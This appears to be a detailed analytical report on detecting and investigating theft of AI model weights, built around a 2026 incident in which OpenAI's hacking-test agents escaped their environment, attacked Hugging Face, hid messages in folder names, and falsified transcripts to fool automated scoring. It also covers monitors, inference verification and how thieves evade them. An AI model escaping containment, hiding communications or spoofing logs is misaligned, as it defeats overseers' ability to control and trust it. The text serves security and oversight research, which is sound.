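The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 produced the most detailed public account of how an AI developer notices, or fails to notice, an intrusion. The attackers were OpenAI's models rather than human spies. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, running them as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and they broke out of the test environment. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report.

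| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave their first known stray file on an internal OpenAI service |
| 12 May | An agent posts a first message to other agents on the service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around this time an internal team sees an agent doing so |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
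| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked, without knowing by whom |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible |
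| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI recognised the attack nine days after it began and 55 days after the agents had first reached the internet. Its staff had several chances to stop the agents before then. Some employees saw the forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test and concluded that the test could continue. They had an innocent explanation, since a program that is supposed to be hacking will look suspicious. Ding also gave Google's investigator an innocent explanation, saying that he was keeping a record of his work.

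On 5 July OpenAI found a serious compromise because the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Staff replaced it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered. The tests resumed two days later, and within a day the agents had regained internet access.

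Even then, OpenAI did not catch the attack itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts this failure among the main findings. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. The alert on 19 July concerned other activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had found the same ones in its own investigation.

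The last alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. A thief with full access could copy a two-terabyte model in a fraction of that time.

OpenAI then had to find its own copies of the model. By 23 July it reported that all work with that family of models had stopped and that it had locked down the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running with little traffic. A developer in a pause would need a complete list of its copies, because a thief could steal the weights from any one of them.

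### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's agents, attacked real companies during tests. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. The earliest breach dated to April, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review, so the public learned of it at least about three months after it happened. Anthropic may have known sooner. In one case a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation.

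Meta announced a similar breach on 5 August, and Google has also reported such behaviour by its agents. Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests for Anthropic and Meta, blamed a setup mistake that left the test environments connected to the public internet. The people running the tests believed the targets were imaginary, so they had little reason to look for real victims.

The Next Web points out that the AI companies disclosed all these incidents themselves and no regulator caught any of them. Hugging Face is a partial exception, because it reported the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. Inspectors in a coordinated pause would have the same problem if they relied on developers to report intrusions.

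### Loud agents and careful spies

A company that overlooked a large group of AI agents for weeks might overlook a single careful spy for much longer. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide some of what they were doing, for example by altering records of their own actions, but they wanted to fool the test's automatic scoring, not the security staff.

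A spy would avoid much of what exposed the agents. They overloaded a service, attacked an outside company that then published its findings, and were still active six days after the attack, when the decisive alert came. Someone who copied the weights and left would do none of this, so there would be no second victim to compare evidence with and no continuing activity to set off another alarm.

The agents also had advantages that a spy lacks. OpenAI had put them inside the research environment, given them credentials for the service and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Strange behaviour could easily be attributed to the hacking test. A spy would have to break in or get hired, then reach the place where OpenAI keeps its weights, which may be better guarded than a test environment.

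OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, and it concerns how AI models behave, so it is of little use in judging whether OpenAI would notice a human using stolen credentials. OpenAI has also tightened its monitoring since July. The incident is therefore poor evidence for how often a careful spy would succeed at OpenAI now, and even poorer evidence about other developers.

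This incident is better evidence that alarms alone are not enough. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and people traced the alert to its source but misjudged what it meant. Justice Department investigators made a similar mistake with SolarWinds in 2020. A spy could benefit from such a mistake without being especially careful, particularly at a company where AI agents regularly behave like hackers.

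The BRICKSTORM hackers are a better guide to the length of the delay than the agents, because the hackers were people trying to stay hidden in technology companies. BRICKSTORM's victims took 13 months on average to discover the intrusion. If the parties in the 36-month example took as long to discover the theft, they would learn of it in month 19, eight months before the state finished. If they took at least 19 months, as F5 did, they would have at most two months left.

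## What can intrusion detection catch while the weights are being held?

A developer guarding a withheld model would want to notice a thief much sooner than BRICKSTORM's victims did. It can record who opens the weight files, plant decoys, monitor its staff and limit how much data leaves its data centre. These measures work best against a thief who is in a hurry or doesn't know the network. An employee who is allowed to handle the weights, or a spy who takes a little at a time, may never set off an alarm. A limit on outgoing data slows the spy even if nobody notices the theft, but a long pause gives the spy plenty of time.

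### Access logs

An access log records which account opened which file, when, and from which machine. Monitoring software compares new entries with the usual pattern and raises an alarm if, for example, a machine that has never handled a model copies a terabyte.

Monitoring file access works well for weights in storage. If nobody has had a reason to open the files for months, a single unexpected read is suspicious. A model in use is harder to monitor because its servers legitimately read all the weights into memory every time they start. A thief who takes over one of these servers finds the weights already in memory. If a thief uses an employee's stolen password, the log attributes the access to that employee.

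An intruder with enough control can also delete or change log entries, as OpenAI's agents did with some records of their own actions. A developer can make this harder by immediately sending each entry to a separate machine that stores entries without ever changing them. Those entries may also help investigators years later, if the developer keeps them that long.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a file or password that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. The developer might put a folder of fake weights next to the real ones, or a fake password among real passwords. Ordinary work never involves a decoy, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an alarm about unusual traffic.

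Decoys catch people who are searching. If some of the stored secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July had been decoys, the agents would probably have triggered one. The staff might still have blamed the hacking test, as they did on 27 June. An engineer who works with the model every day knows which files are real and doesn't need to search. A spy who has spent months reading the company's internal documents may also know.

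### Insider monitoring

The most detailed public plan for watching employees is a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts staff into five levels by their access to the weights and other critical systems. At the lower levels, the developer audits accounts and periodically checks criminal records. At the highest level, it intensively monitors what people do on the isolated systems. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and nobody may be alone in the rooms that house the systems.

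The draft builds on US government guidance that recommends combining computer monitoring with personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. A contented employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service may show neither. Thiergart and her co-authors leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without a government's help. The two-person rule can help even if nobody has spotted the spy, because the spy must recruit or deceive a second employee, and either attempt could go wrong.

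Some of these measures are already in use. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* listed two-person approval for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. But coverage is still incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive groups of computers. That monitoring may mainly concern how people use AI models inside the company, but any gap in it lets an insider work unobserved. At Google, it took 19 months to find the first uploads by an insider, Linwei Ding.

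### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are far larger than secrets such as passwords. A thief who wants a two-terabyte model has to get two terabytes of data out of the building, and the developer can count the bytes that leave and limit how many may leave per day.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If an unusual amount leaves, security software can block the traffic. Anthropic called the controls preliminary, and its security measures at the time were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It expected to lower the limits until even a thief with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model without being noticed first. To set the limits, the company had to find out where its data was going, which also helped it detect other problems.

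The draft SL5 standard requires every system with direct access to the weights to be in an isolated group of machines, with hardware that caps the outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Unlike logs and decoys, which help only if they lead somebody to notice the thief, a cap delays the theft even if nobody notices. The developer can therefore calculate the earliest date a thief could have finished sending a full copy through that connection.

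Under a cap of ten gigabytes per day, a thief would need 200 days to copy the two-terabyte model. The cap has to be below about 5.5 gigabytes per day to keep a thief from finishing during a one-year pause. For a three-year pause, it has to be below about 1.8 gigabytes per day, and for five years about 1.1, which is roughly twice the speed of a dial-up modem. Under the draft standard, developers should choose a cap that makes theft infeasible within "acceptable time scales". In a pause, that means the whole holding period, so a cap that was strict enough for normal business may be too loose.

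A gigabyte a day is well over 100 million words of plain text. That would be enough to serve a research team and perhaps a few dozen partner companies, but not a popular public service. Commercial providers often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres every day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

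Providers can set a stricter limit on outgoing data if they send less. The draft standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that providers could also compress the answers, since text compresses very well, generally better than weights do. The same paper gives the basic argument for such limits: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. But thieves can also compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that this can shrink them enough to weaken the defence considerably.

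A limit also has to cover every outgoing connection from every place the developer stores the weights, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). A forgotten backup on an ordinary server would defeat the limit, as would an overlooked copy like the one OpenAI found in late July.

A network limit also doesn't stop somebody from carrying the model out on a portable drive. A very strict limit may even make drives more common, because the draft standard requires developers to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the limit. Staff would then sometimes have a legitimate reason to carry a model's weights between sites, and guards and two-person rules would have to protect the drives.

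### How inference verification works

A model that serves customers has to send them answers, so the limit on outgoing data can never be zero. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Inference verification is meant to reveal this by having a trusted machine recompute some of the answers and check whether the server altered them.

The method relies on the way a model writes. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the software then picks one at random. The random choices come from a seed, a starting number from which the software calculates the whole series. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model, question and seed should therefore get the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues use this in four steps:

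1. The server writes an answer using a fixed seed.
2. A secure log records the question, the answer, the seed and the exact version of the model.
3. A trusted machine selects some of the logged answers at random and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. The trusted machine compares its tokens with those the server sent. A difference is a mismatch and may be a sign of tampering.

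The trusted machine reads the finished answer and calculates the choice at every position in a single pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than writing the answer again one token at a time. It also needs to check only a random sample of messages. If one percent of messages contain stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The thief must not be able to predict the sample, because otherwise they could send the stolen data in messages that nobody will check.

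### Harmless mismatches

An honest server also produces mismatches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. AI chips change the order depending on how busy they are. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the software picks.

To see how often this happens, Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. The answers split into different continuations at about 5 percent of the points they reached. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a small Llama model on hardware they controlled, the answers split at only 0.2 percent of the points.

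The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as theft. It estimates how likely rounding was to lead to each token and flags the implausible ones. To avoid being flagged, a thief can make only changes that rounding might cause, which leaves little room for stolen data.

### What Rinberg and colleagues found

The researchers tested four freely available Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 500 questions from real users and allowed replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information without exceeding the verifier's limits. That would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200, so with about a terabyte of traffic per day, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

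Nobody carried out a theft in this experiment. The 0.5 percent is an upper limit, and the researchers expect a real thief to get much less out. They acknowledge, though, that a determined thief might find questions and settings with a higher limit than the ones they tested.

The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags. The rate is below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions, and the rest of the paper doesn't settle which is right. A provider that rechecks 10 million tokens a day would get up to 100,000 false flags a day at the first rate and about 1,000 at the second. A developer planning its staffing should assume the higher number. At either rate, it can't investigate every flag separately and needs a rule for combining them, which Rinberg and colleagues leave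 to each developer.

The 200-fold slowdown also holds only if the trusted machine is free of intruders, the log is complete, and the thief cannot control the seed or send data another way, such as through the timing of the answers. The experiment did not include some techniques that many commercial services use to speed up their models. A frontier model with a trillion weights would also be more than 30 times the size of the largest model tested. The method checks only the answers, so it would not detect somebody stealing the weights by copying a backup or using a developer's laptop.

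### A slow theft during a long pause

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by speed. A very fast theft might be over before anyone can react, while one that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to step in. If a theft takes months or years, they argue, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

In a normal market, stolen weights can reasonably be expected to lose value while a thief slowly copies them, because developers release better models every few months. But a pause stops the participants from replacing the withheld model with a better one. If the pause works, the model could be almost as valuable on day 200 as on the first day, so the thief loses much less by waiting.

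The table shows how long a thief could use the complete copy before the pause ends, if the theft starts on the first day. It assumes that a one-terabyte model takes exactly 200 days to steal and a two-terabyte model takes 400.

| Length of pause | Time left with a one-terabyte model | Time left with a two-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 165 days | None, the copy is incomplete |
| 3 years | 895 days | 695 days |
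| 5 years | 1,625 days | 1,425 days |

Verification could therefore protect a two-terabyte model through a one-year pause, but not through the longer ones. If the copying in the 36-month example starts in month 6 but takes 400 days, the state has the whole model in month 19. At double speed, it has the dangerous system around month 34 instead of month 27. The parties gain almost seven months, but the state still finishes before the pause ends.

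Reducing the traffic helps more. With 100 gigabytes of answers per day instead of a terabyte, stealing the one-terabyte model this way would take 2,000 days, longer than a five-year pause. A developer that serves only a few partners might send well under 100 gigabytes a day, and one that takes the model offline prevents this kind of theft.

A slow theft also gives the other defences more time to work. Suppose the developer has a 1 percent chance each day of noticing the thief by some other means. Over 200 days, its chance of noticing rises to 87 percent. This calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the developer's software doesn't monitor the route the thief is using, the chance stays at zero however long the theft takes.

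### Why years of monitoring produce false alarms

Repeating a test also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs one test for theft every day, and each test has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The developer can expect three or four false alarms in a year, 11 in three years and 18 in five. The chance of having none in the first year is less than 3 percent.

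A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.01 percent per day, the chance of at least one in five years would be 17 percent. But such a test would also need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and a patient thief may never leave that much on a single day.

False alarms and missed thefts can both damage a pause. Staff who investigate a false alarm every few months may become less careful with the next alarm. If the developer tells the other parties about every alarm, one of them may leave the agreement over a false one, but if it investigates first, they will learn of a real theft later.

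### A test with a lifetime limit on false alarms

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a way around part of this problem. Warr works at Anthropic and also contributed to the paper by Rinberg and colleagues. The new test uses the same kind of recomputation, but it keeps a running score across answers instead of judging each one separately, so weak evidence from many answers can add up.

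The score works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and before each answer the monitor bets part of it that the answer will contain a suspicious mismatch. The odds are set so that the score won't grow on average if the server is honest.

Suppose 20 percent of an honest server's answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor could make a bet that triples the score if the next answer has one and halves it if not. On an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a thief's changes raise the share of suspicious answers to 60 percent, the score typically grows by almost half with each answer and reaches 200 after about 14 answers.

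In the paper's notation, each answer multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often an honest server produces one, and λ is the size of the bet. In the example, q is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. The monitor can adjust λ as it learns from earlier answers, but it has to choose the value before it sees the next one.

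The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The mathematician Jean Ville published a proof in 1939 that a gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200, however long the game lasts. The chance of a false alarm from an unlucky run is therefore at most 0.5 percent. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they underestimated the honest mismatch rate. The total risk of a false alarm is thus at most 1 percent for the entire time the monitor runs, whether that is a week or five years, whereas the daily test in the earlier example carried a 1 percent risk every day.

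The test averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for how hard a mismatch must be to explain by rounding before it counts as suspicious. Counting every mismatch would reveal very little, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one.

### Results on four models

For each model, the researchers used 250 honest answers to set up the test and another 250 questions to evaluate it. They drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from the second set and recorded how often, and how soon, the test raised an alarm. They simulated one thief who couldn't see the seed and another who could, which made the second thief better at disguising changes as rounding errors. The second thief stole data at a low, medium or high rate.

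| Model | Thief without the seed: typical number of answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed, low rate: thefts detected | Medium rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every sequence, the test caught the thief who lacked the seed, and it raised no false alarms on honest answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, based on the earlier paper by Rinberg and colleagues, that raised an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. It missed that thief every time and raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of the honest sequences. The comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed raising an alarm at the first such token.

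The new test failed almost completely against the thief with the seed on two of the four models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both use only part of their weights for each token, and both produced about three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two, which made the thief's changes harder to detect. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. Checking more than 250 answers might catch some of the thefts that the test missed. But if a thief's changes don't push the number of suspicious answers above the estimate for an honest server, the score won't tend to grow, even after millions of answers.

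The researchers think stealing a whole model could still be slow at the rates their test missed, though stealing a small secret such as a password would not be. The time needed depends on how many tokens the model generates. At the highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 500 trillion tokens to send two terabytes. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about a year and a half, while a withheld model that generates a billion a day for a few partners would take more than 1,400 years.

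### Recalibration

The 1 percent guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same as when the developer measured the honest mismatch rate. A new version of the model, different hardware, updated software or a change in what users ask may require a new measurement. Some of these changes are almost certain during a pause of several years.

If the developer starts a new test after each measurement, each test has its own 1 percent chance of a false alarm. With monthly recalibration over five years, it would run 60 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm could reach about 45 percent. It could instead divide the original 1 percent among all 60 tests, and each would then need a score of 12,000 to raise an alarm. In the gambling example, that takes about 25 answers instead of 14, a small delay in catching a careless thief. But the developer would also have to collect many more honest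 answers or use more cautious estimates of the honest mismatch rate, and more cautious estimates make a careful thief harder to detect.

Another weakness of recalibration is that the developer has to measure the mismatches when it knows the server is uncompromised. If a theft is already under way, the recalibrated test will treat the theft as normal. After cases like BRICKSTORM, a developer can't assume that a server is uncompromised just because nobody has reported a problem.

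### Staged theft tests

A developer can test its defences by staging a theft. An authorised team tries to copy the weights, or a harmless file of the same size, and records whether the defenders notice. The draft SL5 standard requires such tests but lets each developer decide how often to run them.

If the defenders detect all of 59 staged thefts, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its detection rate is at least 95 percent. With a true detection rate of 95 percent, the defenders would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, chance of catching all 59, and with a lower rate the chance would be even smaller. Passing 58 tests would not quite support the same claim, because the chance would be 5.1 percent.

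The same calculation shows how little a few tests prove:

| Result of the tests | Lowest detection rate it supports, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 detected | 55% |
| 59 of 59 detected | 95% |
| 58 of 59 detected | 92% |
| 299 of 299 detected | 99% |

A developer that runs one test a year could pass all five tests in a five-year pause and still be missing almost half of all thefts. Completing 59 tests in a three-year pause would mean running one about every 19 days.

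The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are independent and the defences don't change between them. If the same team uses the same route 59 times in one month, the defenders may learn to recognise that team. A new network or new security staff makes the old results less relevant.

Above all, the result applies only to the kind of theft that the developer staged. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sequential test caught the thief in all 1,000 sequences when the thief lacked the seed, but in none when the thief had it. A developer that had staged only thefts without the seed would have had an excellent detection record but no protection against a thief who had it. Real spies also study the defences before choosing their methods, so they are likely to avoid a route that the developer has tested 59 times.

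Frequent tests can also make a real theft easier to dismiss. Defenders have to believe that each staged theft might be real, or the developer will measure how they behave when they know somebody is watching. But after dozens of recent alarms have turned out to be exercises, they may assume the next one is too, much as OpenAI's responders blamed the hacking test. A developer can reduce this risk by having staff treat every alarm as real until somebody outside the response team confirms that it came from a test.

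## What can an investigation after the fact prove?

If nobody notices a theft while it is happening, the developer can still look for evidence of it later. A single surviving record can prove that a theft took place. Proving that none did is much harder, because investigators would need complete and reliable records of every place where the developer kept the weights, for the whole time it held them. The public inquiries into OpenAI's July incident did not settle whether any weights had left the company.

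### How a compromise assessment works

Investigators begin by deciding what question they want to answer, which machines they will examine and what period they will cover. To find out whether somebody stole the weights, they should include backups, test servers and laptops, and go back to when the developer saved the first usable version of the model. A narrower search costs less, but its result applies only to the machines and dates it covered.

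Next, investigators preserve the evidence. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to this work in 2006. They copy a machine's memory before switching it off, because its contents would otherwise be lost. They also make a disk image, an exact copy of the disk that includes the remains of deleted files. From each copy they calculate a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy later.

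In 2020, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on finding intruders. They warn against repairing affected machines before investigators have saved the data. They also warn that resetting passwords too early can alert the intruder.

OpenAI had to balance preserving evidence against responding quickly. On 5 July, its staff took offline the service that agents had hijacked, and they preserved its storage, which probably helped the company date the agents' first stray file to 20 April. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff reinstalled the software on compromised machines after the alert on 19 July and started rebuilding the whole cluster. The report doesn't say whether they copied the disks first. Twenty-six minutes before responders began stopping the tests, somebody, probably the agents,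 deleted temporary machines and storage that the agents had created.

Once the evidence is safe, investigators search it for traces known from earlier attacks, such as a malicious program or an internet address. Software can check thousands of machines for a long list of these traces, but it will find nothing if the thief used new tools.

The joint advice also suggests searching for rare events, repeated patterns and departures from normal activity. A server that sends five gigabytes to the same outside address every night would stand out, unless the transfers started before the oldest surviving records.

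Investigators then arrange the events by time to work out how the intruder got in and what they could have copied. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the July attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Its staff tried to analyse them with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands. The staff switched to a freely available model on their own machines, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

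The last step is to word the finding. Under NIST's guide, investigators should consider every plausible explanation when the evidence is incomplete, and they may be unable to reach a conclusion. Small differences in wording can matter. OpenAI's technical report states that the incident had "no impact" on customer data. On a piece of software that agents had replaced with their own version, it states only that the company "found no evidence" that anything else had run it. The second statement is weaker because it covers only what the investigators found, not what happened.

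### Evidence of no theft

A company can truthfully report "no evidence of theft" after looking at one laptop for an hour. To have evidence of no theft, its investigators must have searched well enough that they would have found a theft if there had been one. That requires four things:

- The records cover every machine that held the weights and every way of getting data out.
- They cover the whole holding period without gaps.
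- The thief could not have changed them.
- The theft would have left a trace that the investigators could recognise.

In practice, each condition may be only partly met. Suppose the records are trustworthy but cover 90 percent of the places a thief could have used and 80 percent of the holding period, and the investigators would recognise 70 percent of the methods. If these gaps are independent, the investigation would catch only about half of all thefts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

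Records of outgoing data can provide stronger evidence. If a reliable meter on one of a data centre's external connections shows that only 300 gigabytes left during the whole pause, a thief could have sent a two-terabyte model through that connection only by compressing it to at most 15 percent of its size. Investigators would still have to check the other connections and portable drives.

Weights in storage can be easier to check. The developer could encrypt them and keep the key in a device that counts each use. If the count is still zero after three years, nobody has used that device to unlock the files. But a thief might have copied the weights before the developer encrypted them, so investigators would also need records from before the encryption.

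### Logs that no longer exist

The theft of Microsoft's signing key shows how hard it is to investigate without old logs. In September 2023, about three months after the discovery, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that the key had ended up in a crash report (a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when software fails) and that the hackers had used an engineer's account to take it from the company's network. Microsoft said it had no logs showing this theft because of its rules on how long to keep them.

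The Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that Microsoft had never found a crash report containing the key. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider, without establishing which was right. It corrected its public explanation in March 2024, six months after publishing it. Microsoft knew that a theft had taken place, which a developer searching for an undetected theft of weights would not know.

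The table compares common retention periods with a 36-month pause.

| How long logs are kept | Where the figure comes from | Earliest month still covered when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | A common company standard | 33 |
| 6 months | The NCSC's recommended minimum for important logs | 30 |
| 12 months | The minimum in the 2020 joint advice | 24 |
| 30 months | A 2021 White House rule for US federal agencies | 6 |

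In the 36-month example, the state steals the model in month 6. By the end of the pause, the logs of the theft would be gone under the first three rules and about to expire under the fourth.

A developer could keep its logs of access to the weights for years without keeping every other log that long. At a million accesses a day and one kilobyte per entry, three years of access logs would take up about 1.1 terabytes, less than the two-terabyte model itself. However, these logs show only which account opened the files. To find out whether an intruder was using an employee's account, investigators would also need older login and network records, which can be much larger.

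### Records that an intruder has changed

OpenAI's agents falsified some of the records that investigators later used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, drew on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false entries. The agents had replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

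All the false entries that METR and Redwood found were small, obvious experiments. They acknowledged that a better forgery could have escaped them, but said they would then have expected to find intermediate attempts too.

OpenAI's account of the tampering is hard to reconcile with METR and Redwood's. OpenAI stated in its technical report that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood wrote that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the two organizations. The two statements may refer to different logs, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

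OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, one day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it, so the copy may be incomplete or altered. METR and Redwood thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited much before then, because the attempts they saw had failed, but they couldn't rule it out.

A thief trying to fool investigators would have more reason to alter logs thoroughly than agents trying to fool an automatic scoring system. Investigators can compare separate records of the same event, such as a server's log and a network meter's, but this helps only if the thief didn't control both.

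### Insiders, firmware and unknown methods

Even complete, unaltered logs may not expose an insider. If an engineer copies the weights to a new server every week as part of the job, an extra copy made for a foreign intelligence service may look the same. Investigators can compare each copy with the task it was supposed to serve, but they are more likely to do this for someone they already suspect, as Google did with Linwei Ding after it heard about his start-up.

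Attackers can also undermine the evidence by compromising firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer and controls parts such as its disks. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that hackers linked to Russia had hidden in the chip that starts a computer. LoJax could survive a disk replacement, and an image of the disk would not include the copy in the chip.

In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in the management chips of HP servers. The malware blocked firmware updates but displayed messages saying they had succeeded. Investigators therefore can't rely on a chip's own reports to tell whether it is infected. They may have to read the chip with separate equipment and compare its contents with the manufacturer's original, which is slow work in a data centre with thousands of machines.

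Investigators can also miss a method because they don't know to look for it. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages in files. After staff rebuilt the service, the agents wrote messages in folder names instead. The part of the service they used contained about 20 million files and folders, including about 1.2 million that belonged to the message board. Anyone who searched only file contents would have missed the messages in folder names. A thief could similarly hide pieces of the weights where nobody expects data.

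### What the 2026 inquiries covered

Three inquiries examined OpenAI's side of the incident.

| Inquiry | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | What the agents did and why the safeguards failed | The company investigated itself |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | Whether OpenAI had understood the agents' actions correctly | OpenAI doesn't list the findings it checked |
| METR and Redwood | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together | The review ended at 13 July and excluded the extent of the security breach |

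CrowdStrike's work came closest to an outside compromise assessment. In a 29 July update, OpenAI (2026) said CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help keep the findings confidential.

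METR and Redwood published much more detail, but on a narrower subject. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data METR and Redwood reviewed came from 7 July or later. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They could request data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and no mandate to check OpenAI's own investigation. The agents gained their deepest known access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, six days after the review period ended.

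The choice of data affected what the researchers could find. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for terms connected with known steps in the attack. On the third, OpenAI added a larger set from agents that had used the main message board, and the researchers significantly expanded and revised their report. To test how complete the data was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the data included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This check couldn't show whether the data was missing agents that had never posted on the board, and an agent quietly copying weights might never have posted there.

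The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called this unacceptable and objected that the researchers had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity. METR had argued earlier that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

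The public can check little of OpenAI's account. Forlini notes that Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely text. State officials may be able to see more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Such demands can preserve only records that still exist, so if a company deletes its logs after 90 days, an order issued on 1 August cannot preserve logs from before 3 May.

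### Did a copy of OpenAI's weights leave the company?

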